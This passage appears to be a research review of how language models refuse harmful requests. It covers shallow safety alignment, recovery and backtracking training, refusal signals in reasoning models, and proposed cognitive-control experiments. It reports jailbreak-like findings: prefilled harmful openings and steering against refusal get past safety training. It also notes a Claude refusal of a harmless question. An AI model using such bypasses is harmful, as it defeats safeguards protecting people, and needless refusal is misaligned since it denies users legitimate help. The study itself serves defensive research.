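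The same pressure can keep a refusal going. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which presents its results as preliminary, describes a case where Claude refused a harmless question about detecting a weapon and wrongly implied that the user wanted to make one. The response had opened with "I do not provide", so the sentence needed something objectionable to follow. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features partway through, Claude finished the sentence with an accurate description of the question.

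### Safety training and the first few tokens

Claude did stop eventually. In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that other chat models often did not, and traced the problem to training. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared how a chat model and its base version predicted each token. Their measure was the KL divergence,

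D = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token v. Suppose the chat model gives "I" 90% and "Sure" 10%, and the base model gives the reverse. Then D = 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76. If the two models agree, D is 0.

In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had started, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

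Training can look successful in spite of this, because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Suppose training lowers the first factor from 0.7 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9 (these numbers are invented). The product falls from 0.63 to 0.0009, and the model passes almost any ordinary test. Training also provides little signal for changing the second factor. The example responses people write don't start to help with something harmful and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal produces no harmful openings for the grader to penalise.

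The opening words alone strongly affect whether a response is harmful. When the researchers started the base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 69% to 2% in Llama 2 and from 85% to 1% in Gemma, although neither model had any safety training. The chat version of Llama 2 almost never gave a harmful response on its own, but it did so 42% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when they supplied the first 40.

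A model can start to refuse and still produce harmful content. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, grouped requests by the strength of the model's initial signal to refuse. Of 68 requests with a fairly strong signal, between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 still led to harmful content. They studied how to protect code-writing models during fine-tuning on harmful examples. Such fine-tuning may weaken the link between the opening of a response and the rest of it.

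A model with shallow training of this kind can refuse when the request triggers it, but has little ability to stop partway. Ordinary refusal rates can't reveal the gap. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, call the two abilities safe entry and recovery, and define the recovery probability r(w) as the chance that a model eventually refuses after it has written the words w. It depends on every possible next token v:

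r(w) = Σ P(v, given w) × r(w followed by v)

They prove that if training never evaluates the model after a particular compliant opening, two models can fit the training data equally well even though one always recovers from that opening and the other never does. The two models' ordinary refusal rates differ by at most the probability of reaching the opening. If that opening is "Sure" and it occurs in one of every thousand responses to harmful requests, the rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. The proof assumes that a model can change its predictions after one opening without affecting its predictions after others. Real networks share weights across openings, so training on one may help with another, but Llama 2's results suggest that the benefit can be small.

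### Training a model to stop partway

Qi and colleagues also tried a remedy. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a response begins harmfully and then refuses. The harmful part was empty half the time and otherwise 1 to 100 tokens long. After this training, the model completed a harmful answer 2.8% of the time when given its first five tokens, down from 42%, and 4.5% of the time when given 40 tokens, down from 57%. Its score on a general helpfulness test fell only slightly. In the terms used here, the training taught the model to refuse at a new time, after a harmful answer has begun.

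In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B to take back a partial answer that had become unsafe by writing a special reset token. Software then deletes everything up to that token before the user sees the response, although the model can still attend to the deleted text. Compared with similar training without resets, this reduced unsafe responses to 1,033 harmful prompts from 5.2% to 1.5% in Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% in Gemma.

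Llama reset on 49.9% of these prompts, even though the comparison model gave unsafe answers to only about 5%. Most of the resets therefore can't have prevented an unsafe answer that ordinary training would have allowed. The researchers report that models sometimes reset after writing something safe. A model that can retract its words may also start to comply more often. In one example, Llama wrote "Sure," and reset immediately. If this is common, the training replaced some refusals at the outset with resets after the model had begun to comply, and a higher reset rate would not mean that the model was more inclined to comply before training.

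Later methods delete less of the answer. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets a model return to any point in its answer and replace only the faulty part, because a full reset discards pages of good text over one bad sentence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and then specifies how far to go back. Both methods are more like editing a draft than stopping a movement. Circuit breakers (Zou and others, 2024) instead train a model so that its internal representations break down when it produces harmful text, and the answer fails whether or not a refusal replaces it.

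Other researchers have tried to extend ordinary safety training deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed the tokens of harmful answers about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did between positions 20 and 100. Akhondzadeh and colleagues train a model on its own responses to altered harmful requests. A frozen copy that sees the original request supplies the target probabilities at every token, so the model gets feedback after the compliant openings it produces. At every length of compliant opening they tested, this model refused or deflected more often than one trained with an earlier method, but it still refused too many harmless requests.

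Recovery training can also become less effective as the harmful answer gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started the model's response with much longer harmful answers and checked whether it refused within the next 50 tokens. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained for recovery refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original model refused at most 1.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

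In the same study, the researchers restored refusals by inserting the template tokens that open the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. In several open models, a linear probe at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, and did consistently worse at the last ordinary word of the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's judgement of harm was present throughout but inaccessible. The cache may instead have held only the evidence of harm, with the model forming the judgement when it processed the inserted tokens. Under either explanation, the model had not been using the evidence to refuse.

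Strengthening the harm signal is less effective late in an answer. According to *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), models that continue a harmful answer still represent the harm as strongly as when they refuse. Restoring the signal's influence over the first half of the response brought back as many refusals as restoring it throughout. Restoring it over the second half brought back almost none, and restoring it at the first token alone brought back only 9%. This fits the earlier finding that a harmfulness direction works much better when researchers add it at every token, but suggests that most of the effect comes from the early tokens.

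Together with the example of Claude refusing after a full stop, these results suggest that a late refusal requires both a harm signal and a suitable point in the text to begin. The start of a turn is such a point because training has attached refusals to it, and the start of a sentence is a weaker one. This is still a hypothesis, since the comparison spans different models and kinds of intervention, and a single experiment on one model could overturn it.

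### Where reasoning models settle the outcome

Reasoning models can recognise a problem while reasoning, before they have given the user anything harmful. If they do, the reasoning should affect whether they refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, plus 500 more borderline ones for this comparison. A model wrote five reasoning traces for each prompt and five final responses from each trace. A second model scored how far each response complied, from 0 to 1.

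The researchers then compared two standard deviations: that of all 25 scores for a prompt, and the average for the five scores that share a trace. If two traces lead to scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 overall and 0 within each trace, so the choice of trace explains everything. These are the averages over all prompts:

| Model | All responses to a prompt | Responses from the same trace |
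|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning causally affects refusal. The averages overstate the effect, though, because small groups of scores vary less than large ones. Suppose 24 of the 25 responses score 0 and one scores 1. The overall standard deviation is 0.196. Within traces, it is 0.4 for the trace containing the 1 and 0 for the other four, for an average of 0.08. This is 59% lower, although one differing response is almost no evidence that traces matter. The falls in the first three models are smaller than this, and only GPT-OSS-20B's, at 93%, is clearly larger.

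Individual prompts provide better evidence. On some, about half the responses complied, yet responses from the same trace almost always agreed. If traces made no difference and each response were a coin toss, five responses from one trace would all agree 1 time in 16, and this would happen for all five traces on about one prompt in a million, (1/16)⁵. The researchers found at least 32 prompts close to this pattern in each of the two models they studied further, so the trace must matter on those prompts.

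They used the resampling method described earlier on these prompts to find where in the trace the outcome becomes fixed. In the distilled Llama model, new continuations often had the same outcome after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, agreement between continuations grew more gradually over the whole trace.

Very similar first sentences could lead to opposite outcomes. For one harmful prompt, the distilled Llama model had an average compliance score of 0.98 over 15 continuations when its reasoning opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might...", and 0.00 when it opened with "someone is asking me how to...". These openings had nearly the same effects on the distilled Qwen model. In other examples, openings that mentioned a user or a person asking usually led to refusal, while those that treated the task as the model's own more often led to compliance, with some exceptions.

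On such prompts, then, the distilled Llama model deliberates little about whether to refuse. A random draw between two openings can decide that, and the rest of the trace follows from the opening. The model's own output triggers the refusal, but so early that there may be no compliant answer to override.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may be responsible. The DeepSeek models learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning traces, and may have picked up the form of deliberation without its function. GPT-OSS-20B went through reinforcement learning and specific training to reason about safety policies. It is also more than twice as large, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

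### A refusal signal that drops

Some reasoning models seem to register a harmful request throughout their reasoning and then answer it. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal from last-layer activations and applied it at every token from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the probe's refusal score rose during reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which are the fixed template that closes the reasoning. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop.

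This "refusal cliff" is the best candidate so far for a goal that a language model maintains over time. A reasoning trace can put hundreds of tokens between the request and the reply, and a steady refusal signal across them would resemble the sustained prefrontal activity that Braver expects from proactive control. The signal is reactive with respect to the request, which triggers it, but it would be in place before the final answer.

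We can be less sure that the level stretch shows an intention to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so it may have learned to detect harm rather than an intention to refuse. In that case, the model would have recognised harm throughout without ever preparing to refuse, as in the cases of informed compliance described earlier.

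The researchers traced the drop in the refusal score to a small number of attention heads, mostly in the deeper layers. Lesioning 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful responses to under 10%. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it does not show that their effect is specific to the closing tokens, because the lesion changed the heads' output throughout the text. Both reported outcomes, the probe's score and the rate of harmful responses, would also improve if the lesion made the model refuse indiscriminately.

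*First Token Matters*, a September 2026 study, places the drop at the start of the reasoning instead. It measured activations along refusal directions taken from ordinary chat models related to each reasoning model. The signal was similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful request, but at the first token of the response it fell in the reasoning models and stayed high in the chat models. These reasoning models usually begin with "Okay", even before a refusal. That first word depended mostly on instruction words such as "write", and less on the harmful words than the chat models' first word did.

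Making the reasoning start with the single word "Safety" cut harmful responses from 37% to 4% in the distilled Llama model and from 49% to 20% in the distilled Qwen model. Longer phrases were not reliably better. The signal in the distilled Llama model also dropped at the first token on harmless prompts, so part of the drop on harmful prompts may just reflect how this model starts to reason.

The two studies probably measured different things, since they examined some of the same distilled models and a single refusal signal can't both collapse at the start of the reasoning and stay high until the end. If Yin and colleagues' probe mostly detects harm, the models could still recognize harm after the push to refuse has gone. That would also fit Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the first sentence often fixes the outcome. The cliff would then be the point where the probe can detect an outcome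 that was already settled.

The studies also seem to disagree on whether reasoning helps a model refuse. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, it refused more often. But *Beyond a Single Direction*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports that reasoning reinforces refusal. In the distilled Llama model, steering against refusal reversed 39% of refusals when the researchers kept the original reasoning trace and 70% when they removed it. When the model wrote a new trace under steering, 94% of refusals reversed. The new trace alone kept 48% of that effect after the steering stopped.

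Both results make sense if a reasoning trace supports whatever conclusion it is heading towards. Removing a trace that argues for refusal makes the refusal easier to overturn, and cutting short a trace that is working towards an answer makes the answer less likely. Because the trace is text, later tokens can attend to it at every layer, and it can preserve a decision after the activations that produced the decision have changed.

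### Is the cliff a kind of goal neglect?

Psychologists call it goal neglect when people understand and remember an instruction but fail to act on it. In experiments by John Duncan and others in the 1990s, people read out letters from one side of a screen until a symbol indicated which side to read next. Some ignored the symbol, although they could still state the rule afterwards. A model that detects harm throughout its reasoning but still answers the request looks similar.

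The comparison suggests asking the model about the rule it failed to follow. *Any-Depth Alignment* includes a test of this kind, although it uses partly written answers rather than reasoning traces. Gemma 2 9B almost never refused to continue a harmful answer when 500 tokens of it were already in place. When the researchers asked the model whether its previous response was harmful, the refusal rate rose to between 95% and 99%. The same question led it to reject at most 3.4% of responses on seven ordinary benchmarks, so it was not simply agreeing with the suggestion that a response was harmful. Like Duncan's participants, the model could draw on the relevant knowledge when asked but did not otherwise act on it.

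Goal neglect also predicts that a reminder should help more when the model has recognised the harm than when it hasn't. *First Token Matters* provides some evidence for this. It trained a single artificial token that, placed at the start of the reasoning, acts as a reminder but contains no information about the request. In the distilled Llama model, the token cut harmful responses to plain requests from 37% to 2%, but only from 51% to 23% for requests that used deception to hide the harm. The paper likewise suggests that deceptive requests interfere with the recognition of harm, which the token can't repair.

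The suppressing heads fit the comparison less well. A neglected goal fails because it is too weak to guide behaviour, even if nothing opposes it. If those heads actively suppress refusal, the failure is closer to another response overriding refusal.

Goal neglect also assumes that the person adopted the goal. The cliff appears in distilled DeepSeek models, and Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek documents no specific safety training for them. These models may have learned to recognize harmful requests from their teacher's traces without firmly learning to refuse them. If so, their goal of refusing was weak from the start rather than neglected.

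## Experiments that could tell early non-generation from late override

Of the studies described so far, those that look for the trigger of a refusal rarely check whether a compliant answer was forming, and those that follow refusal words through the layers rarely vary the trigger. To separate the four accounts of a refusal, an experiment would have to vary the trigger and check for a forming answer in the same model and on the same requests.

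Two proposed behavioural tasks, an AX-CPT for refusal and a stopping task for text, could help distinguish early non-generation from late override. Nobody seems to have published either one for a text model. Most of the internal measures that would accompany them already exist, but researchers have usually applied them separately and to different models.

### An AX-CPT for refusal

In this version, the cue letter becomes an early notice that permits or forbids a topic, the wait becomes filler text, and the probe letter becomes a request that the model would normally answer or normally decline.

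Suppose the model is an assistant for an invented museum and has a fact sheet about the museum's coins and their donors. Each trial opens with a notice that the Roman collection is open or closed to questions that day, followed by a few paragraphs of museum news. A visitor then asks for either the age of a Roman coin, which a model would normally give, or the home address of the coin's donor, which it would normally decline to give. The model should answer only if the collection is open and the visitor asks for the coin's age.

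| Trial type | Early notice | Request | Correct response | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX | Permits the topic | Normally answered | Answer | 40% |
| AY | Permits the topic | Normally declined | Decline | 10% |
| BX | Forbids the topic | Normally answered | Decline | 10% |
| BY | Forbids the topic | Normally declined | Decline | 40% |

In an AY error, the model gives out the address after reading that the collection is open, and in a BX error, it gives the coin's age although the collection is closed. A model that uses the notice to prepare before the request arrives should lean towards answering after a permission, which would lead to more AY errors, and towards declining after a prohibition, which would lead to fewer BX errors. A model that consults the notice only when the request arrives should make more BX errors, because the request gives it no reason to decline.

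Suppose one model makes 12 AY errors and 3 BX errors in 100 trials of each type. With the correction that Gonthier and colleagues used, its error rates are 12.5/101 = 0.124 and 3.5/101 = 0.035, and its index is

(0.124 − 0.035) / (0.124 + 0.035) = 0.56

A second model makes 2 AY errors and 14 BX errors. Its corrected rates are 0.025 and 0.144, and its index is −0.71. On a simple reading, the first model uses proactive control and the second uses reactive control. At these proportions, getting 100 trials of each rare type takes 1,000 trials in total.

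The first model might also have misunderstood the rule. If it takes "the collection is open" as permission to answer anything about the collection, it will make AY errors without preparing. Researchers could check this by putting the notice after the request in some trials. The model then can't use the notice to prepare, so any AY errors that remain probably come from misunderstanding the rule. The change in the index between the two orders would be better evidence of preparation than the index itself.

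### Strengthening the habit and stretching the delay

In the human task, frequent AX trials create the urge to press "target" at an X. The AX-CPT data in *Using Graph Convolutional Networks to Address fMRI Small Data Problems* (2025) come from versions in which 60% to 70% of trials are AX. A chat model already has a habit of answering ordinary questions from its training. To strengthen that habit during the experiment, researchers would have to run many trials in one conversation, because a model that sees each trial in a fresh conversation can't learn the proportions. They could then compare a run with 70% AX trials to one with equal numbers of all four types. If the history strengthens the habit, BX errors should be more frequent in the 70% run.

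A long conversation also exposes the model to its own mistakes. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, studied the n-back task, in which the model compares each letter with the one n steps earlier. On the 2-back version, Gemma 2 27B started correctly but drifted about halfway through towards comparing each letter with the one just before it. The more of these errors the researchers planted in its history, the more it favoured the 1-back comparison. In a refusal AX-CPT, the program should therefore replace the model's earlier responses with correct ones before each new trial.

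Hu and Lewis also found that one model, Qwen 1.5 14B, compared neighbouring letters from the start, even after a full demonstration of the 2-back task. It scored 9%, apparently because it was doing a different task, in which case the score wouldn't measure its memory. Studies of people exclude participants who fail the easy trials for this reason. The fMRI study kept only those who got more than 44% of AX trials and more than 50% of BY trials right. A model that chose at random between answering and declining would nearly meet those thresholds, so the thresholds for models should be much higher. The model should also be able to state which requests the notice covers.

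The delay could range from no filler to several thousand tokens. In the mathematical model of the AX-CPT in *A Normative Theory of Decision Making from Multiple Stimuli*, someone who completely forgets the cue does best by reacting to the probe. A transformer doesn't forget this way because the notice stays in its cache, but it may be less likely to attend to the notice after a long stretch of other text. Researchers could add distraction by including notices about other collections in the filler. Gonthier and colleagues caution that the effects of distractors in the human task are hard to interpret, because they might make people stop preparing or just make their preparation less effective.

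With a language model, researchers can test this more directly by letting the model read the notice and the filler normally, then blocking attention from the request onwards to the notice's tokens. If the model still follows the notice, the activations at the filler tokens must have carried the rule forward. If it no longer does, it was relying on attention to the notice when the request arrived, as reactive control predicts. Blocking attention to an equally long piece of filler would show how much the blocking itself disrupts the model.

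### A stopping task for text

The proposed stopping task uses harmless material. The researchers instruct the model to write something long, such as a description of how to bake bread, and to end its reply at once if a certain marker appears. At a chosen token, a program pauses the model, adds the marker to the text and lets the model continue. The researchers count the tokens the model writes after the marker. On other trials, the program inserts a different marker, which the model should ignore, to check that the interruption alone doesn't stop it.

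Some human versions of the task adjust the delay after each stop trial, as *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (2026) did. *Core Components of Emotional Impulsivity* (2025) instead drew delays at random from six fixed values between 100 and 600 milliseconds. Random draws from fixed positions suit a language model better, because the stop marker is always in place before the model computes the next token, so the model is not in a race with the signal.

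The natural measure is the chance of stopping at each token:

h(k) = runs that stop at token k / runs still going at token k

Suppose 10 of 100 runs stop at the first token after the marker, 9 of the remaining 90 stop at the second, and 60 of the remaining 81 stop at the third, which follows a full stop. For runs that reach each token, the chances of stopping there are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.74. The average number of tokens before stopping would hide the jump at the end of the sentence. Researchers could test whether Claude's tendency to finish a sentence before refusing is a general feature of how models stop by placing markers in the middle of a list, before a comma and before a full stop.

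The closest existing test is for speech models. *DuplexAct* (2026) evaluates models that can listen while they speak, and measures the time from the start of a user's interruption to the end of the model's turn. It then checks whether the model stays silent while the user is still talking. A text version should include a similar check, because a model could acknowledge the marker and then go back to writing about the bread.

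Reasoning would also suit these experiments. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) studies models that keep reasoning when told not to, and cautions that a model may appear to comply while hidden reasoning continues.

The stopping task measures whether a model can stop on cue, but not whether it uses that ability when it refuses. Researchers could test this by giving the task to a model before and after training it to recover from harmful openings. If the training also makes the model stop faster on harmless text, such as bread recipes, recovery probably draws on a general ability to stop. If not, the model has more likely learned a response specific to harmful text.

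### What existing batteries have found

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 human tasks to text, ran them on 54 open models and compared the results with human data. In the go/no-go task, participants respond to one colour and hold back for others. The models responded wrongly on 25% of no-go trials and people on 21%, a gap too small to be reliable. None of the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more made this error.

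The models never had to withhold a response, so their excellent performance doesn't demonstrate self-control. They wrote either "PRESS" or "WITHHOLD" on every trial, which made the task a choice between two words. A closer equivalent of a go/no-go task would require an empty reply on no-go trials.

The text version of the Stroop task preserves more of the original conflict. The models had to name a colour label while ignoring a colour word. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% when the two agreed to 55.5% when they clashed, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models gave the distracting word on 37.6% of the clashing trials, which accounts for more than four fifths of their errors, so most errors were the prepotent response rather than random mistakes. In the nine largest models, conflict raised the error rate by only about 4 percentage points more than it did in people, and the interval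 around that estimate includes zero.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, did not use go/no-go or Stroop. They gave six open models a card-sorting test and the flanker task, in which participants respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore its neighbours. When the neighbours called for the opposite response, the models were right 40% to 60% of the time and people 93% to 96%. But there were only two responses, so a model that guessed whenever the letters disagreed would also score about 50%. Unlike the Stroop errors, these don't clearly show the wrong response winning.

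Two of their findings are useful for designing a refusal AX-CPT. The probability of the correct answer dropped on conflicting trials even when the model answered correctly, so probabilities can reveal interference in a model that makes no errors. This is useful for large models, which may make too few AY and BX errors for the index to be informative. Reasoning also raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on conflicting trials from 47% to 91% but used several hundred tokens, so researchers should run the task with and without reasoning.

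Longer lists seem to strengthen the habit of reading a word instead of naming its colour. According to Neuroscience News, GPT-4o named colours with 91% accuracy on very short Stroop lists but only 15% on lists of 40 words. TechRadar reports that GPT-5 in its thinking mode could do the task without error by writing and running a program. Experimenters studying control should therefore switch such tools off.

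For current models, the most relevant results come from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents working on multi-stage analyses stop when a prerequisite has failed. With ordinary instructions, GPT-6 Astra stopped in 23% of the cases where it should have, and went ahead in 82% of the cases where it should have. An instruction that accepted a justified stop as a completed task changed these figures to 79% and 67%. The paper describes this as a trade-off, but if every error was the opposite choice, the agent also got better at telling the cases apart. Discriminability rose from

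z(0.23) − z(0.18) ≈ 0.18 to z(0.79) − z(0.33) ≈ 1.25

Twelve of 13 agents stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have. Any stopping task needs both trials where the agent should stop and trials where it should continue, because an agent that always stops would look perfect on the first kind.

### Measuring the competition inside the model

Behaviour can show what a refusal depends on, but not whether a compliant answer lost out on the way. For that, researchers could use the logit lens at the last template token to follow compliant and refusing words through the layers, reporting the two separately for the reasons given earlier. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* pools eight words of each kind with a formula that adds up their exponentials:

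pooled score = ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^s₈)

Several moderately likely openings then count together. Two words that each score 2 would give a pooled score of 2.69.

The results depend heavily on which opening words the researcher tracks as signs of compliance. Epifantsev and colleagues counted the opening words of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to open questions on sensitive technical subjects. When the model did not refuse, it began with "The" 31% of the time and "To" 28% of the time. A researcher who tracked only "Sure" would miss most compliant answers to these questions and might conclude that none had formed. The list of words should come from the model's own answers to similar requests.

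Patching can then test whether the competition affects refusal. Hu, Wang and colleagues have already done part of this by tracing where a signal is sufficient for refusal. Copying activations in the other direction, from harmless requests into harmful ones, would test which parts of the refusal process are necessary.

Copying the whole residual stream at the last position is uninformative near the output, because the stream there already holds a nearly finished prediction. To test for late override, researchers should replace only what a window of late layers adds to the stream, using the average of what those layers add across many unrelated prompts. This average neither favours nor opposes answering the prompt being tested. If the model then gives a coherent answer, and a compliant word was the top prediction just before those layers, the layers were probably overriding that prediction.

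Researchers should also steer one window at a time, unlike in the experiments that removed a direction everywhere. The windows could be the text before the request, the request itself, the template and successive parts of the response. Because the model processes later tokens using cached results from earlier ones, removing a harm signal at the request may also weaken it at the template. Researchers could remove the signal at the request and restore it at the template. If the refusal returns, the signal at the template is enough by itself to produce it.

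*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows why even a narrow intervention needs a comparison. Kazei studied questions that small models couldn't answer, where they sometimes declined and sometimes confidently made up an answer. A single push to the activations at the last token of the prompt made Qwen3 1.7B begin every reply with a refusing phrase, but only about a third of those replies went on to refuse, and the rest gave an answer. Writing the refusing phrase for the model, without changing its activations, produced the same refusal rate.

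In that model, steering seems to have affected the reply only through its opening words. These were refusals over missing knowledge, so the result may not carry over to harmful requests. Still, any study that steers a model at the start of its reply should include a control condition with the same opening words and no steering. Only an effect beyond that of the control is evidence that steering changed more than the opening words.

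A probe for the content of the withheld answer, with the control question proposed earlier, would complete the set.

### What each account predicts

The table gives the four accounts' predictions for refusals. "Gain" means a probe predicts the withheld answer better than it does when the model refuses a different question about the same subject.

| Account | Refusal AX-CPT | Logit lens at the start of the reply | Change that should stop the refusal | Answer probe |
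|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standing disposition | Positive index; the model follows the notice even with attention to it blocked | No compliant word leads | Altering activations before the request | No gain |
| 2. Recognition while reading | Negative index; blocking attention to the notice removes its effect | No compliant word leads | Removing the harm signal at the request | No gain |
| 3. Override within a pass | As for account 2 | A compliant word leads in the middle layers, then falls | Averaging out what the late layers add | Gain, at least for short answers |
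| 4. Stopping partway | Negative index; some correct refusals follow the start of an answer | A compliant word leads at the output | Removing the harm signal after the reply has begun | Gain, which grows as the reply proceeds |

The AX-CPT separates the first account from the others, but it can't distinguish recognition from override within a forward pass because both begin with the request. Making that distinction requires the logit lens and the late-layer test.

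Two of these predictions are weaker than they look in the table. A missing gain in the probe column is weak evidence, since probes can miss an answer. Removing the harm signal at the request should also stop a refusal under the third account, because the late layers also depend on that signal. Only the second account predicts that averaging out the late layers should damage the wording of the refusal without releasing an answer.

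Since one model may use different routes for different requests, researchers should report plainly harmful and borderline requests separately.

### Pitfalls and their controls

Redundancy can hide a component's causal role, because backup features like those Prakash and colleagues described may take over after a lesion. Researchers can control for this by removing components in groups as well as singly. They can also hold later components at their values from the intact run, so that backups can't switch on, and measure the lesion's direct effect. According to the related-work survey in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), patching estimates also contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and copied activations. Closely matched pairs of requests reduce that distance.

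*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions, including patching, can push activations outside their normal range, as steering can. Sometimes this is harmless because the unusual part of the activation doesn't affect the output. At other times, the model gives the expected response through a pathway it never normally uses, and the experimenter mistakes that pathway for the model's usual mechanism.

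A partial safeguard is to measure how unusual each altered activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, collects activations from ordinary runs and computes the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from their average in units of their normal variation. For two uncorrelated numbers with averages of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the activation (2, 2) has a distance of

√((2/1)² + (2/2)²) = √5 ≈ 2.24

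The library flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs. But a fixed limit of 2 is questionable for long vectors. With 100 independent numbers, an ordinary activation lies about √100 = 10 from the average, so the library would flag nearly everything. Researchers should set the limit using ordinary activations held out of the calculation.

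Researchers could also steer along a path that stays among natural activations, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does, and see whether the effect persists. To test their checks, they could follow *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, which adds to a model pathways that have no effect on its ordinary prompts. Since the researchers know where those pathways are, they can test whether a detector flags interventions that succeed through them.

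The logit lens can also mislead at early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers tend to rank common words highly as a statistical guess, before the model has processed much of the context, and that later layers replace most of these guesses. "The" is a very common word and also Llama's most frequent opening for a compliant answer. If it ranks first at layer 5 and a refusal later replaces it, the early ranking may reflect only how common the word is, and the model may never have been preparing to comply.

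The control is to measure how strongly "The" leads at the same layer on unrelated prompts, and count only the excess. Researchers also need evidence that the lens would detect a prepared answer if there were one. When Epifantsev and colleagues turned their questions into multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped in the middle layers, regardless of how often the models refused the open version. If the same lens detects that jump but finds no compliant answer in the open version, the absence is more informative.

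Probes can learn a task from the question alone, so Kazei compared each probe with four simpler predictors that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject, and counted only the improvement over the best of them. For telling refusals from invented answers, the improvement was 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3 1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was 2.2 points, no more than the variation between rounds of testing. For predicting whether Qwen would answer correctly, the improvement was at most 3 points, although the probe's raw accuracy looked respectable.

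As Kazei notes, this comparison still slightly favours the probe, because it uses the best of 29 probe layers but only the best of four simpler predictors. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and testing it on another would remove that advantage.

Finally, harmful and harmless requests often differ in more than harm, such as in length, tone or subject. Kazei found a similar problem with another kind of refusal. All 147 of Qwen's refusals concerned events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. A probe trained on the full set could have learned to detect recent dates, so Kazei also compared refusals with wrong answers to questions about the same period.

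For harmful requests, the equivalent is to use pairs that differ in one word, along with harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Changing one word can still change the subject, for example from a weapon to a cake. The museum task avoids this problem on its BX trials because the model should answer a question about a coin under one notice and decline the same question about the same coin under the other.

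## Where the comparison with human control fails

The reasoning behind the experiments proposed above comes from research on people. It makes some assumptions about brains that are not true of transformers, including that keeping a goal in mind takes effort.

### The price of keeping a goal active

Braver's case for two modes of control depends on the fact that keeping a goal active takes up working memory that other tasks could use. In one experiment Braver cites, people prepared when they expected a short list to remember, and their brain activity rose during the wait before the probe. When they expected a list too long to hold in memory, activity fell during the wait and rose when the probe appeared. The patterns differed even on trials where the lists were equally long.

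A standard transformer has no such trade-off. Attention at each new token compares a query vector with every key in the cache, so using an instruction from 2,000 tokens ago takes no more computation than ignoring it. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* that a task that requires memory in people may only require a model to find text still in its context window.

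This also makes maintenance hard to distinguish from retrieval. If a model looks up an instruction again at every token, a recording will show a goal signal at every position, much like sustained prefrontal activity, even though the model has maintained nothing between tokens. Braver describes reactive control as reactivating a goal repeatedly, so a model that does this at every token would look proactive. The steady refusal signal that Yin and colleagues found during reasoning could come from such repeated retrieval.

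One reply is that looking things up can fail. The attention weights at a position add up to 1, so other text competes with the instruction. Suppose an attention head gives the instruction a score of 2 and each of n other tokens a score of 0. The instruction's share of the attention is

e² / (e² + n)

which is 0.42 with 10 other tokens and 0.007 with 1,000. Training can compensate by raising the instruction's score, and a score of 6.6 would restore the share to 0.42. Instructions therefore don't have to weaken with distance, and how much they do in a given model is an empirical question. GPT-4o's poor accuracy on long Stroop lists might be an example, but a model could fail on long lists for other reasons, such as repeating its own mistakes.

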